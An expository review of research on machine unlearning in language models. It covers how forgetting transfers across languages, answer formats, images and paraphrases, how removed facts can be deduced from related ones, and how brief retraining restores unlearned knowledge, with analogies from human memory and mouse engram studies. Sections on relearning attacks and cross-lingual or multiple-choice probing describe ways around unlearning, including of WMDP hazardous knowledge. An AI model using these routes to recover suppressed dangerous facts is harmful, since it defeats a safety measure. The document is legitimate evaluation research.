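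Newer models did better overall, but not on every language pair. After unlearning in English, Llama 4 narrowly failed in both native-script Hindi (p = 0.085) and romanized Hindi (p = 0.095). It would have passed both at the usual threshold of 0.05.

### One store or one for each language

To find out why languages differ, Lizzo and Heck looked at the weights. UNLEARN first trains a small set of weight changes, one layer at a time, to capture what the model needs for a task, such as answering questions about the forgotten authors in Hindi. It then removes the overlap with other tasks. If $\mathbf{t}$ is one direction in the weights for the task and the $\mathbf{o}_j$ are directions for a related task, the part unique to the first is

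$$\mathbf{t}' = \mathbf{t}-\sum_j\frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{o}_j}{\mathbf{o}_j\cdot\mathbf{o}_j}\,\mathbf{o}_j.$$

With $T$ for the full matrix of task weights and $T'$ for its unique part, the method subtracts a mixture of the two from the model:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W-\alpha T'-(1-\alpha)T.$$

The same procedure can separate what all languages share from what is specific to each. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in every language but left most of the model's utility intact, whereas removing the part specific to one language mainly affected that language.

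This looks more like a single store that each language needs its own component to use than a separate copy for each language. Answering in Hindi seems to need both the common part and the Hindi remainder, since removing either one impaired Hindi answers. Unlearning that damages only the language-specific component could therefore block Hindi questions while the fact stays available.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, suggest that the language-specific component matters most when the model produces its answer. They taught Qwen 2.5 7B the TOFU facts in one language, then had it forget two authors in the same or another language, mainly by training it to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer. After learning the facts in English, the model answered 93% of the English questions about those authors and 11% of the German ones. But when the researchers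 asked in German and told it to reply in English, its score rose by 61 points, so the model could retrieve the facts from German questions but had trouble giving the answers in German.

This may explain why a model that had learned facts in Turkish lost 55 points in Turkish after unlearning the English questions. Before unlearning, it answered 99% of questions in Turkish but only 11% in English. Training against a route that hardly works can damage one that works well, presumably because both lead to the same stored information. The effect depends on the languages. Unlearning in German lowered an English-taught model's score by 17 points, while unlearning in any of the other four languages did not lower a Chinese-taught model's score in Chinese.

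Xiang and colleagues compared activations before and after unlearning and found that the early and middle layers represented a question and its translation about as similarly as before. Most of the change was in the later layers, which fits suppression of the answer better than removal of the fact. But they acknowledge that similar activations don't prove that the model is retrieving the fact. *OFMU* (2025) also mixed languages, pairing a question in another language with an English answer, and reports that NPO and SimNPO held up less well on such questions.

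### Choosing an answer instead of producing it

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tested the same knowledge about 200 famous people in four formats: open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice, and open questions that the model had to answer one character at a time. The table shows how much the probability of the right answer fell on Llama 3 8B after unlearning, both for the people the model should forget and for people it should still know.

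| Method and people | Open question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, people to forget | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Refusal training, people to keep | 48% | 29% | 5% | 14% |
| NPO, people to forget | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| NPO, people to keep | 6% | 21% | 7% | 5% |

Refusal training mostly taught the model to stop answering open questions, whoever they were about. It used question-answer pairs, and its effect shrank as the test format became less like them. NPO trained on running text and worked about as well on fill-in-the-blank prompts as on questions, but it lost much of its effect when the answer was a multiple-choice letter. Ye and colleagues explain that training lowers the probability of "1947" in text about Stephen King's birth, but not the probability of "A", which may be the answer to a multiple-choice question.

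Before we take the multiple-choice results as evidence of stored knowledge, we need to allow for guessing and for information in the options. Let $g$ be the score of a model that never learned the facts and $k$ the share of questions on which the tested model knows enough to choose correctly. If it does as well as the first model on the rest, its score is

$$P = k+(1-k)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{P-g}{1-g}.$$

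With four equally plausible options, $g$ is 0.25. NPO lowered Llama 3's multiple-choice score from 71.5% to 57.5%, which lowers $k$ from 0.62 to 0.43. The raw score fell by 20% but $k$ fell by 30%, so the raw score understated the forgetting because it included correct guesses.

The options may also contain clues. A model that knows nothing about a writer could, for example, rule out an implausible birth year or notice that only one option fits the profession mentioned in the question. If such clues raise $g$ to 0.40, NPO's effect becomes a 45% fall, close to the 53% for fill-in-the-blank questions. The evidence that NPO left recognisable knowledge behind therefore depends on a baseline that Ye and colleagues did not measure. Their conclusion about refusal training is safer, because the effect of that training on multiple choice would still be only 13%, compared with 34% on fill-in-the-blank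 questions.

Even after these corrections, $k$ doesn't measure the ability to recall the fact. The options put the answer in the prompt, so the model can start from the answer and use any link from it to the person, as with a reversed question. Partial knowledge, such as a weak association between the person and the answer, may also be enough to pick the right option, as in recognition tests with people.

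Spelled-out answers avoid this difficulty because they offer no options. In English, a model usually produces a common word as one token, and spelling it one character at a time requires different tokens. In Llama 3, gradient ascent reduced the probability of the right answer by 42% on ordinary questions but by only 15% when the model had to spell it. Both tasks require the same knowledge, so this is better evidence than multiple choice that unlearning had suppressed particular tokens. The result did not carry over cleanly to Mistral 7B, where NPO reduced spelled-out answers by 80% but also reduced them by 72% for people the model was supposed to remember, which suggests general damage.

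Ye and colleagues propose instead changing how the model represents the person, for example so that it processes "Stephen King" as "Donald Trump". On Llama 3, this reduced the probability of the right answer by 71% on open questions and 60% on fill-in-the-blank questions, but by only 25% on multiple choice. The method changes what the name retrieves without erasing what the model stores about King, so a question that doesn't use his name could still retrieve those facts.

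### A picture instead of a name

A model that accepts images can look up a person from a photograph. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tested this with 250 well-known people, places, films and other subjects that the models recognised from both name and picture. They applied unlearning to Qwen3-VL-8B with either texts that named the subject or the same texts with a picture in place of the name. The test pictures were different from the training pictures. These are the accuracies with NPO.

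| Test question | Before unlearning | After unlearning with names | After unlearning with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the name | 85.1% | 49.8% | 62.9% |
| With the name, reworded | 82.0% | 55.6% | 66.3% |
| With a picture | 82.6% | 71.0% | 45.2% |
| With a picture, reworded | 79.4% | 69.4% | 53.8% |

Unlearning with names lowered accuracy by 35 points on the original questions, 26 on reworded ones and 12 on pictures. About three quarters of the effect carried over to new wordings, but only about a third to pictures. In one of the paper's examples, the model answered that it didn't know the exact location when asked where Taylor Swift was born, but gave the right town when given a picture of her.

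Forgetting transferred better from pictures to names than from names to pictures. After training with pictures, scores fell by 37 points on pictures and 22 points on names. The same asymmetry appeared with all four methods and on a larger Qwen model. Liu and colleagues don't establish the cause. The model may first identify the person in the picture and then use the same facts that the name would retrieve, in which case training with pictures would also weaken part of the route from the name.

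The drop in accuracy on the original questions overstates the targeted forgetting, because accuracy on facts the model should have kept also fell by 15 points after unlearning with names. But the comparison between names and pictures is unusually well controlled, because both routes worked before unlearning, and the fact and the expected answer were the same.

### Facts learned in several wordings

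Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that facts learned from several wordings were easier to unlearn. If each wording had given the model another way to reach a fact, those facts should have been harder to unlearn. The researchers taught models facts about invented people, using either one description of each fact or three. For example, "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" might appear with "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". They then applied either gradient ascent or a method that trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original.

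Stronger unlearning usually removes more of the knowledge the model should keep, so the researchers measured this trade-off across a range of unlearning strengths. They plotted retained knowledge against remaining unwanted knowledge and measured the area under the curve. They scaled both quantities to their starting values, so an area of 0.5 means that both fall at the same rate, and an area of 1 would mean that the unwanted facts disappeared without any loss of the knowledge the model should keep.

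Models that had learned from three descriptions did at least as well in 44 of 48 comparisons on wordings they had never seen, and in 39 of 48 on wordings from their training. But half of the comparisons used an unscaled area, which is higher for models that know more to begin with, and learning from three descriptions had raised Llama 2's initial score on new wordings from 0.47 to 0.68. In one comparison, the scaled areas were equal at 0.62, but the unscaled area was higher with three descriptions, at 0.57 to 0.53. On the scaled measure alone, models that had learned from three descriptions did at least as well in about four fifths of cases, and their average advantage was only about 0.03.

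The evidence that varied wording makes facts easier to unlearn is modest, but there is no sign that it makes them harder to unlearn. Shared storage would explain this. A model trained on one description can tie the fact to that sentence's particular words, whereas training on several descriptions favours what they have in common, such as the person and the relation. Any question about the fact would then depend on the same stored material, so unlearning one wording would weaken the rest. This explanation is conjecture, since Wu and colleagues measured only the models' predictions.

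It also concerns different wordings of isolated facts. When the training texts were short biographies that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, most scaled areas were close to 0.5, so unlearning removed both at about the same rate. Results improved when the task was to forget everything about a person, and when each fact had its own sentence. Real documents usually resemble the mixed biographies. The models learned all of these facts during fine-tuning, and facts from a model's original training may behave differently.

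### Unlearning on many paraphrases

An obvious remedy is to include many wordings of each question in the forget set. This could teach the model to suppress the fact under any wording, or just under the wordings used in training. Only tests with questions left out of training can distinguish these outcomes.

Singh and colleagues used each method to train the model on five wordings of every question, then tested it on different wordings. The share of facts that the model still gave at least once fell from 76% to 32% with SimNPO, 12% with RMU and 6% with NPO. Their own method, which trains the model to reply "No idea", reduced the share to 0% and kept the model's general answers nearly as good as the original's. Suppression therefore spread beyond the trained wordings. But with two other methods, the share fell to 1% and 2%, then rose to 40% and 51% after further training on unrelated material,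 so a model can score low on new wordings while much of the knowledge is still recoverable.

These figures don't show how much the extra wordings contributed. Wu and colleagues compared unlearning on one new description of each fact with unlearning on several, and tested both on further wordings. On the scaled measure, using several descriptions did better in 13 of 16 comparisons and worse in one. The average gain was about 0.05 for the subtraction method and about 0.01 for gradient ascent.

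An extension of the earlier calculation with overlapping keys suggests when the remedy should work. Suppose unlearning silences $n$ wordings with the smallest possible change to a layer's weights, and the activations for any two wordings have the same cosine $c$. A new wording then keeps

$$\frac{1-c}{1-c+nc}$$

of its original response. The result is the same whether the wordings share one stored copy or each has its own. With $c = 0.61$, as in the earlier estimate for reworded questions, training on five wordings instead of one lowers the response from 39% to 11%. With $c = 0.1$, it lowers the response only from 90% to 64%. With no overlap, the response never falls, however long the list.

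Paraphrases of one English question probably overlap a lot, which would explain why suppression spreads to new paraphrases. Questions that use another script, another answer format or a picture may overlap much less with them, so training on more English paraphrases would do little to suppress those routes. People trying to extract a fact can also search for prompts unlike any in the training.

Training on several languages gives similar results. Lizzo and Heck had the multilingual model Aya 23 unlearn the TOFU authors in every version except one, then tested it on that one. On native-script Hindi, p was 0.040 after unlearning in English alone, 0.178 after unlearning in romanized Hindi alone, and 0.201 after unlearning in all the other versions. On native-script Chinese, the corresponding figures were 0.046, 0.116 (with romanized Chinese) and 0.124. Most of the benefit may therefore have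 come from the romanized version of the same language, and a test that leaves out only one of two similar versions can make forgetting look more general than it is.

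## Working the fact out from related facts

A model that no longer states a fact in any wording or language may still know other facts that imply it. Suppose a model has unlearned that Ana is Ben's mother. If it can still say that Ana is Cleo's mother and that Cleo is Ben's sister, anyone can put the two answers together. We can draw this as a graph, with a node for each person and an arrow for each relation:

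```
Ana ---- mother of ----> Cleo ---- sister of ----> Ben
 |                                                  ^
 +------------ mother of (unlearned) ---------------+
```

Unlearning has removed the lower arrow, but the upper path still leads from Ana to Ben. The conclusion is not quite certain, because Cleo and Ben could be half-siblings with different mothers.

Here the forgotten fact is the conclusion, and the model can infer it from related facts without storing it. When the question is which city Daphne Barrington's work opened in, the forgotten fact is instead a step towards the answer.

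### Who puts the facts together

A user can work the fact out by asking the model for each supporting fact and drawing the conclusion. The model can also work the fact out alone, most easily if it writes out the steps. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, the models did well if they could write out the steps, but performed at chance level if they had to answer immediately. Immediate answers improved when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one of them was a real fact from the model's original training.

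Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46% and 18%, rising to 60% and 34% when meaningless filler followed the question. Forbidding written reasoning therefore no longer reliably stops a model from combining facts it knows well.

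Reasoning models write a long *trace* before they answer, which gives the forgotten fact another place to appear. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that the trace can reveal unlearned information even when the final answer does not. On the WMDP questions about dangerous knowledge, a judge model found such leaks in 19.7% of traces. Later work aims to remove the information from the trace too. *REDaCT* (2026) requires that the trace neither reveal the forgotten information nor allow it to be reconstructed indirectly, and *CiPO* (2026) has a judge rate from 0 to 1 how far the trace "retains, reconstructs, or hints at" it. Because one score covers all three, a high value does not show whether the model remembered the fact or worked it out.

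Results vary for questions that use the forgotten fact as a step. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six kinds of these questions on three models. One kind chains facts together. For example, naming the continent where Louis Joseph held citizenship normally requires knowing that he was French. After NPO, Llama 3.1 8B lost 72% of its original accuracy on direct questions and 61% on chains, but only 31% on questions that work by eliminating alternatives. After gradient ascent, it lost more on chains (83%) than on direct questions (72%). Some of the variation probably comes from guessing, since a model that knows nothing about Louis Joseph can still guess Europe, and elimination questions narrow the choice further.

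### The first tests of deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. A model has *deeply unlearned* a fact if nobody can use a given set of rules to deduce it from the facts the model retains. Their dataset contains 400 family relations and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, along with 48 rules for deducing facts, such as the one used to deduce that Ana is Ben's mother.

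Removing any of several sets of facts can block every deduction of the target fact. Wu and colleagues call such a set minimal if removing only part of it would leave a deduction possible. They measured what share of a minimal set a model had lost (recall) and what share of all other facts it had kept (accuracy). They unlearned 55 facts, one at a time, with four methods on four models. No method averaged 80% on both measures. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, keeping 77% of the other facts when recall reached 80%. Even 80% recall can fall short of deep unlearning, because if part of a minimal set remains, the target is still deducible unless the model has lost other facts that block the deduction.

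Fixed rules miss evidence that makes a fact likely without proving it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore collected the related facts that an unlearned model was still confident about, and had a judge model rate how strongly those facts supported the target fact. In most settings, unlearning looked at least 20% less effective by this measure than when the model was asked about the target fact directly.

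In one example, the model no longer had high confidence that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still output the claims that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the forgotten fact from these claims. This inference is much weaker than the one about Ana, because an owner's association with an architect doesn't establish who designed a particular building. Whether such cases count as failures depends on how certain the person trying to recover the fact needs to be.

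### Finding the supporting facts and cutting them

If a model can infer the target fact from supporting facts, an engineer can unlearn some of those too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called DUMIC for choosing which ones. It works in three stages on the model as it was before unlearning.

The first stage searches for paths. Starting from the target's subject, the program queries the model for related facts, records the people and things in the answer, and repeats the process for each of them until it reaches the target's object or a length limit. An answer contains only part of a model's knowledge, so the program also decodes activations from the middle layers into words with the *Jacobian lens*. This suggests names that the model represented internally but did not output. The program then prompts the model to check whether a relation connects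 each name to the path.

In the second stage, another model discards paths that don't support the target. For example, Fay might be Ana's mother and Ben's grandmother. That connects Ana to Ben, but Ana could be his aunt. The program also drops facts that the model can't pick out in a multiple-choice test, and weights the rest by the model's confidence in them.

The last stage computes a *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path from subject to object. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to remove facts with lower confidence.

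Here is an invented graph of five facts that support "Ana is Ben's mother". Ana is Cleo's mother and Dan's wife, Dan is the father of both Cleo and Ben, and Cleo is Ben's sister. The numbers are the model's confidence in each fact.

```
Ana ------ 0.9 -----> Cleo ------ 0.6 -----> Ben
 |                     ^                      ^
 |                    0.5                     |
 |                     |                      |
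 +------- 0.8 ------> Dan ------- 0.7 --------+
```

Three paths lead from Ana to Ben: through Cleo, through Dan, and through Dan and then Cleo. The first two share no facts, so any cut must remove at least one fact from each. The lowest weights on those two paths are 0.6 and 0.7, so every cut has a total weight of at least 1.3. Removing "Cleo is Ben's sister" and "Dan is Ben's father" has a total weight of exactly 1.3 and also breaks the third path, which ends with the step from Cleo to Ben, so this is the minimum cut. Removing the weakest fact on every path would raise the total to 1.8, because it would also remove "Dan is Cleo's father", which is unnecessary.

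The engineer adds the two facts to the forget set and runs an ordinary unlearning method such as NPO. If it works, the model can no longer name Ben's father or sister, although the request was only about his mother.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books. They scored how much the model's confidence in the supporting paths had fallen, where 1 means every path was broken. They also checked how many of its answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. These are the results for NPO with an added retain term.

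| Forget set | Qwen3.5 27B: paths | Qwen3.5 27B: neighbours unchanged | Gemma 4 31B: paths | Gemma 4 31B: neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |

In this case, one of the more favourable ones, the cut led to somewhat less forgetting but much less damage. With gradient ascent on Qwen, it raised the path score from 0.80 to 0.93, while the share of unchanged neighbours fell from 89% to 75%.

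Part of the improvement also comes from training on more examples. The cut enlarged Qwen's forget set from 100 examples to 236. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only set to the same size, between a quarter and two thirds of the cut's advantage remained, depending on the method. The cut also damaged neighbouring facts more in every case. The neighbour test leaves out the supporting facts, so it doesn't count the 136 extra examples that the model was trained to forget.

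A cut can break only the paths that the search finds. Even with the Jacobian lens, which increased the number of paths by two thirds, the search kept only 1,376 for Gemma, about half as many as the researchers found in a graph built from the books. Some deductions also don't form a path. For example, from the facts that Ben's mother is either Ana or Gia and that she isn't Gia, a model can deduce that she is Ana.

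### Does a derivable fact count as known?

Wei and colleagues do not count a fact as unlearned if a capable adversary could infer it from the model's other answers. The model that still knows about Cleo therefore does not meet this standard, no matter how it responds to direct questions about Ben's mother.

Judged against the reference model, however, the minimum cut removes too much. A new model trained on everything except the statement that Ana is Ben's mother will still learn about Cleo, and it can make the same deduction. The minimum cut therefore leaves a model with less knowledge of Ben's family than one that was never trained on the statement. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that removing data from training doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce something like it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), for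 example, researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and it could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning.

The reference model is the better standard for the narrower question of whether unlearning removed a stored fact, because a model's ability to deduce the fact is not evidence that the old association survived. An auditor can test for deduction by removing the supporting facts. If the model then stops giving the answer, it was probably deducing it from them.

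But the standard depends on what the forget set contains. If it includes every document that links Ben to Ana's family, the reference model can't make the deduction either, and the two standards agree. Bogen and colleagues stress how hard it is to decide what belongs in the forget set. Much of the dispute is about what the person asked to have removed.

In privacy cases, whether it matters that a model can still infer a fact depends on the harm. Someone who objects that a company used their data without consent may be satisfied once the data has no influence on the model. Bogen and colleagues note that later inferences may then be acceptable if they draw only on data that the company processed with proper consent. But if Ben was adopted and his mother's identity is secret, disclosing her name harms him whether the model remembered it or deduced it. California's privacy regulators take a similar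 view of inferred information when a business uses it to profile someone. However, protecting Ben's secret may mean removing facts about Dan and Cleo, who didn't request any removal.

Derivable facts matter less for copyright, since US law protects a book's expression and not the facts it contains. A model that works out that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings hasn't copied J. K. Rowling's prose. Matching the reference model doesn't ensure that a model avoids infringement, because an output can be too similar to a protected work that was never in the training data. Bogen and colleagues show a picture resembling Mickey Mouse from an image model trained only on openly licensed images, some of which were personal photographs that included the character.

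The case for Wei and colleagues' definition is strongest for dangerous knowledge. Instructions for a weapon are as harmful when a model derives them as when it recalls them, and a reference model that could derive them would be just as unsafe. But the supporting facts are often ordinary science, and RMU already made its model worse at introductory virology. A minimum cut would not necessarily spare the most useful science, because its weights measure the model's confidence in a fact, not the fact's usefulness. It also cannot remove what users already know or can look up, and they can add a missing step to the prompt.

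## Signs of stored knowledge when every question fails

An unlearned model may fail every question an auditor can think of about Daphne Barrington, in every direction, wording and language. The fact could still be stored, because a better cue might retrieve it. The auditor can look for evidence of this without finding that cue, either by teaching the material again to see whether the model learns it unusually fast or by examining the storage directly. Psychologists and neuroscientists used both methods long before anyone tried them on language models.

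### Savings

Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), described how he memorised rows of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake. He learned the same rows again after intervals of about 20 minutes to 31 days. If $L$ is the time needed at first and $L_t$ the time needed after an interval $t$, the *savings* are

$$Q = \frac{L-L_t}{L}.$$

*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) gives the example of someone who needs 25 repetitions to learn something on the first day and 20 to relearn it on the second, which saves 5/25, or 20%. Ebbinghaus saved 58% after 19 minutes, 34% after a day and about 20% after a month. Dros spent 70 hours repeating the experiment on himself and got a similar curve.

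Under one assumption, savings equal the share of the memory that has survived. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, suppose that study adds strength at a constant rate $\nu$, so the first session produces a strength of $\nu L$. If a fraction $f$ survives, relearning has to supply the rest:

$$\nu L = f\,\nu L + \nu L_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{L-L_t}{L} = f.$$

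The result doesn't depend on how strong the memory was at first. The assumption of a constant learning rate fits Ebbinghaus's data well, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for a language model. If a model relearns a fact in half the usual number of steps, we can't conclude that half of the fact was left.

People also get better at memorising lists in general, which can make the second session faster even if nothing remains of the first. To rule this out, a tester has to compare how fast people relearn the old material with how fast they learn new material in the same session.

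### Pairs that people could neither recall nor recognise

Thomas Nelson developed such a comparison in the 1970s. People learned pairs of numbers and nouns and were tested on them weeks later. Nelson then had them study the pairs they had missed, some unchanged and others with the partners shuffled. Both sets contained numbers and nouns from the original list, so only memory for the pairing could give the unchanged pairs an advantage. In 1978, Nelson found this advantage, known as savings, even for pairs that people had failed to recognise.

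People in that experiment had practised recalling the pairs, not recognising them, so the recognition test may have been a poor match for what they had learned. Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, reversed this bias by training 35 students on 20 pairs, such as 17–QUEEN, until they had recognised every pair once. Two to four weeks later, the students recalled fewer than 20% of the pairs and could match only about one in seven of the rest to the right partner. They then studied each pair once more, for five seconds. These are the results for the pairs they had neither recalled nor recognised.

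| Test after one more look | Original pairs | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Recall within 8 seconds | 38.3% | 25.3% |
| Recall without a time limit | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| Recognition | 46.0% | 33.7% |

The original pairs had an advantage on every test, though it was only borderline significant on the test without a time limit. Part of the gap may exist because a leftover link between 17 and QUEEN made the new pair, 17–RIVER, harder to learn. But that would also mean that some memory of the old pair remained.

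Groninger and Groninger suggest that studying a pair again may remind a person how they first connected its two items. For example, someone might have linked 49 to MONEY through the gold rush of 1849. Seeing 49 alone no longer reminds them of the gold rush, but seeing 49 and MONEY together might. In that case, relearning works partly by restoring a lost cue.

Savings also appear after retrieval-induced forgetting, in which practice recalling *orange* makes *banana* harder to recall. In *Accelerated relearning after retrieval-induced forgetting*, Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2008) found that people gained more from relearning words like *banana* after this kind of forgetting than without it. That would be surprising if the practice had erased those words from memory.

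The longest interval on record is 67 years, in a test of one person. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021) tested Richard Atkinson, a co-author, on lists of adjectives he had memorised for his dissertation. He correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words when they came in the original order and 1.6 when the order was scrambled, without realising that the words came from the dissertation. Maxcey and colleagues call the result suggestive and give no statistics, since one man's scores could differ this much by chance.

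### Reaching a memory with light

Neuroscientists can sometimes bypass the cue by using genetically altered mice in which the neurons active during an experience, called *engram cells*, become sensitive to light. A mouse that gets shocks in a particular box later freezes when it returns there. Injecting the mouse right after the shocks with anisomycin, a drug that blocks the production of new proteins, prevents most of this freezing. In 2015, neuroscientists at MIT reported that mice given the drug still froze in a different box when light activated their engram cells. The next day, the original box still didn't make them freeze, so the light had not restored ordinary recall.

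In *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026) repeated this type of experiment with a stronger treatment that added a second drug, cycloheximide.

| Injection after the shocks | Freezing in the original box | Freezing in a new box under light |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water (9 mice) | Normal | Yes |
| Anisomycin (8 mice) | Reduced | Yes |
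| Anisomycin and cycloheximide (7 mice) | Reduced further | No significant effect |

In the anisomycin group, light could retrieve the memory but the box could not. In the last group, neither worked, as we would expect if the memory had never properly formed. Kim and colleagues suggest that anisomycin alone stops the connections between engram cells from growing stronger, while the combination also stops new connections from forming, but they did not test this.

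If stimulating cells with light fails to bring back a memory, that doesn't prove the memory is gone, any more than failure with an ordinary cue does. In the MIT experiments, flashing the light at one part of the hippocampus 20 times a second did not bring back the memory, but flashing it four times a second did. Kim and colleagues used only the faster rate, at a different site, so some other pattern of stimulation might have worked on their third group.

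The review *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* points out that light also changes the excitability of neighbouring neurons, so an improvement in memory may not come from the engram cells alone. Mice that never got a shock are a good control. In an experiment described in *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, mice got shocks at 17 days old, an age from which they normally forget such events. At 63 days, light on the cells labelled in infancy made the mice freeze. It had no such effect on mice that had visited the same box without shocks, although they had just as many labelled cells. The experiment also extends the finding from memories that anisomycin interrupted as they formed to memories that were forgotten naturally.

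However, freezing shows that the cells can still trigger fear but doesn't measure how much the mouse remembers about the box.

### Retraining an unlearned model

The equivalent of relearning for a language model is brief further training. Researchers can train the unlearned model on the forgotten facts and measure how quickly it recovers them, or train it on different material and check whether the forgotten facts return. The second test is easier to interpret because an answer absent from the new training must come from what the model already had, unless it guessed.

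Several experiments have found that further training can bring back knowledge a model was trained to forget. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Retraining on 10% or 30% of the forget set substantially restored the rest of it, and in most cases even harmless training brought back some of the knowledge. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.

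Knowledge can also return by accident. Yoon and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. A company that adapts such a model for its own purposes could therefore undo some of the unlearning.

To interpret any of these results, we need to know what the same training does to a model that never knew the facts. Let $G_{\text{unlearned}}$ and $G_{\text{reference}}$ be the gains of the unlearned model and the reference model on the forgotten material after identical training. The evidence for stored knowledge is the difference,

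$$G_{\text{unlearned}} - G_{\text{reference}}.$$

If the unlearned and reference models both gain 30 points, the new training may have taught the facts, or taught the models to guess better. Yoon and colleagues ran this control for TOFU. They trained the reference model on each of their two relearning sets for up to 47 steps, and it never produced any of the target authors' names. Unlearned models given the same training did produce them, sometimes all of them. This is among the best evidence that common unlearning methods leave facts in the weights.

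This comparison can give opposite results on different datasets. *UNO* (2025) took image generators that had unlearned one class of image and retrained them on 20 examples of that class. On celebrity faces, every unlearned model produced more images of the forgotten class than the reference model, which had never seen the class. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer, so unlearning had made the class harder to teach. Each figure comes from one run and 128 images, so small differences mean little, but the reversal shows why a result on one dataset can't be generalized to others.

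A model can also fail to relearn because unlearning has damaged it more generally. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained to unlearn the WMDP material on dangerous knowledge. The model unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects, and one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. Across the 11 models, those whose internals had changed most on the forgotten material tended to recover most (a rank correlation of 0.65). Some of that correlation is automatic, because a model on which unlearning had no effect has no lost accuracy to regain.

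Comparisons of recovery also need to account for each model's score after unlearning. A model that falls to 30% and returns to 50% gains 20 points, while one that falls to 45% and returns to 55% gains only 10 but ends with the higher score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore saved each model after every round of unlearning and compared versions with nearly identical scores on the forgotten facts. Even in these matched comparisons, models recovered less when unlearning included the paper's method, which targets minor components of the model's activations.

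None of these tests includes a control like Nelson's shuffled pairs. A tester could teach the unlearned model that Barrington directed some other work and measure how long that takes. If the model learns the false title as quickly as the true one, fast relearning shows only that it learns facts about Barrington quickly, not that it had kept this one.

### Topic or sentence structure

As one might expect, *BLUR* (2025) reported that unlearned models recovered more of the forgotten material when they were retrained on text that overlapped more with it. The paper compared three kinds of text. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, these were descriptions of Harry, passages about wizards in general, and "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that printers use as filler.

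Yoon and colleagues argue that the experimental design produced this ranking. The three sets differed in size, so one pass through each gave the models different amounts of training, and recovery fluctuated from step to step. When they gave every set the same number of training steps and took the best result for each, the closest topic's advantage mostly disappeared. For Harry Potter, even lorem ipsum restored about as much as the descriptions of Harry.

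They proposed that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic, and tested this on TOFU. The models had to forget ten invented authors, and the test asked for an author's full name given details such as a place and date of birth. One relearning set asked other questions about the same authors. The second asked for full names again, but of different authors. To measure similarity, the researchers counted $d$, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other:

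$$\text{similarity} = 1-\frac{d}{\text{length of the longer text}}.$$

The second set scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the first scored 0.23. The second set restored more names with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, it restored names within a few updates, while questions about the authors themselves restored none.

That last result seems odd at first, because the training questions about the authors contained their names. In one pair, the question is where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born and the answer is Kuwait City. The test reverses this direction, with Kuwait City and a birth date in the question and the name as the answer. Under the reversal curse, such training should help little on the test, which may also explain why the reference model learned nothing useful from it.

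The two relearning sets differ in direction as well as in topic and wording, because only the set about other authors trains the model to answer a description with a name. A fairer test of topic would include questions about the forgotten authors that also go from description to name, without giving away the names. The evidence that structure matters is good, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of sentence form from the effect of question direction.

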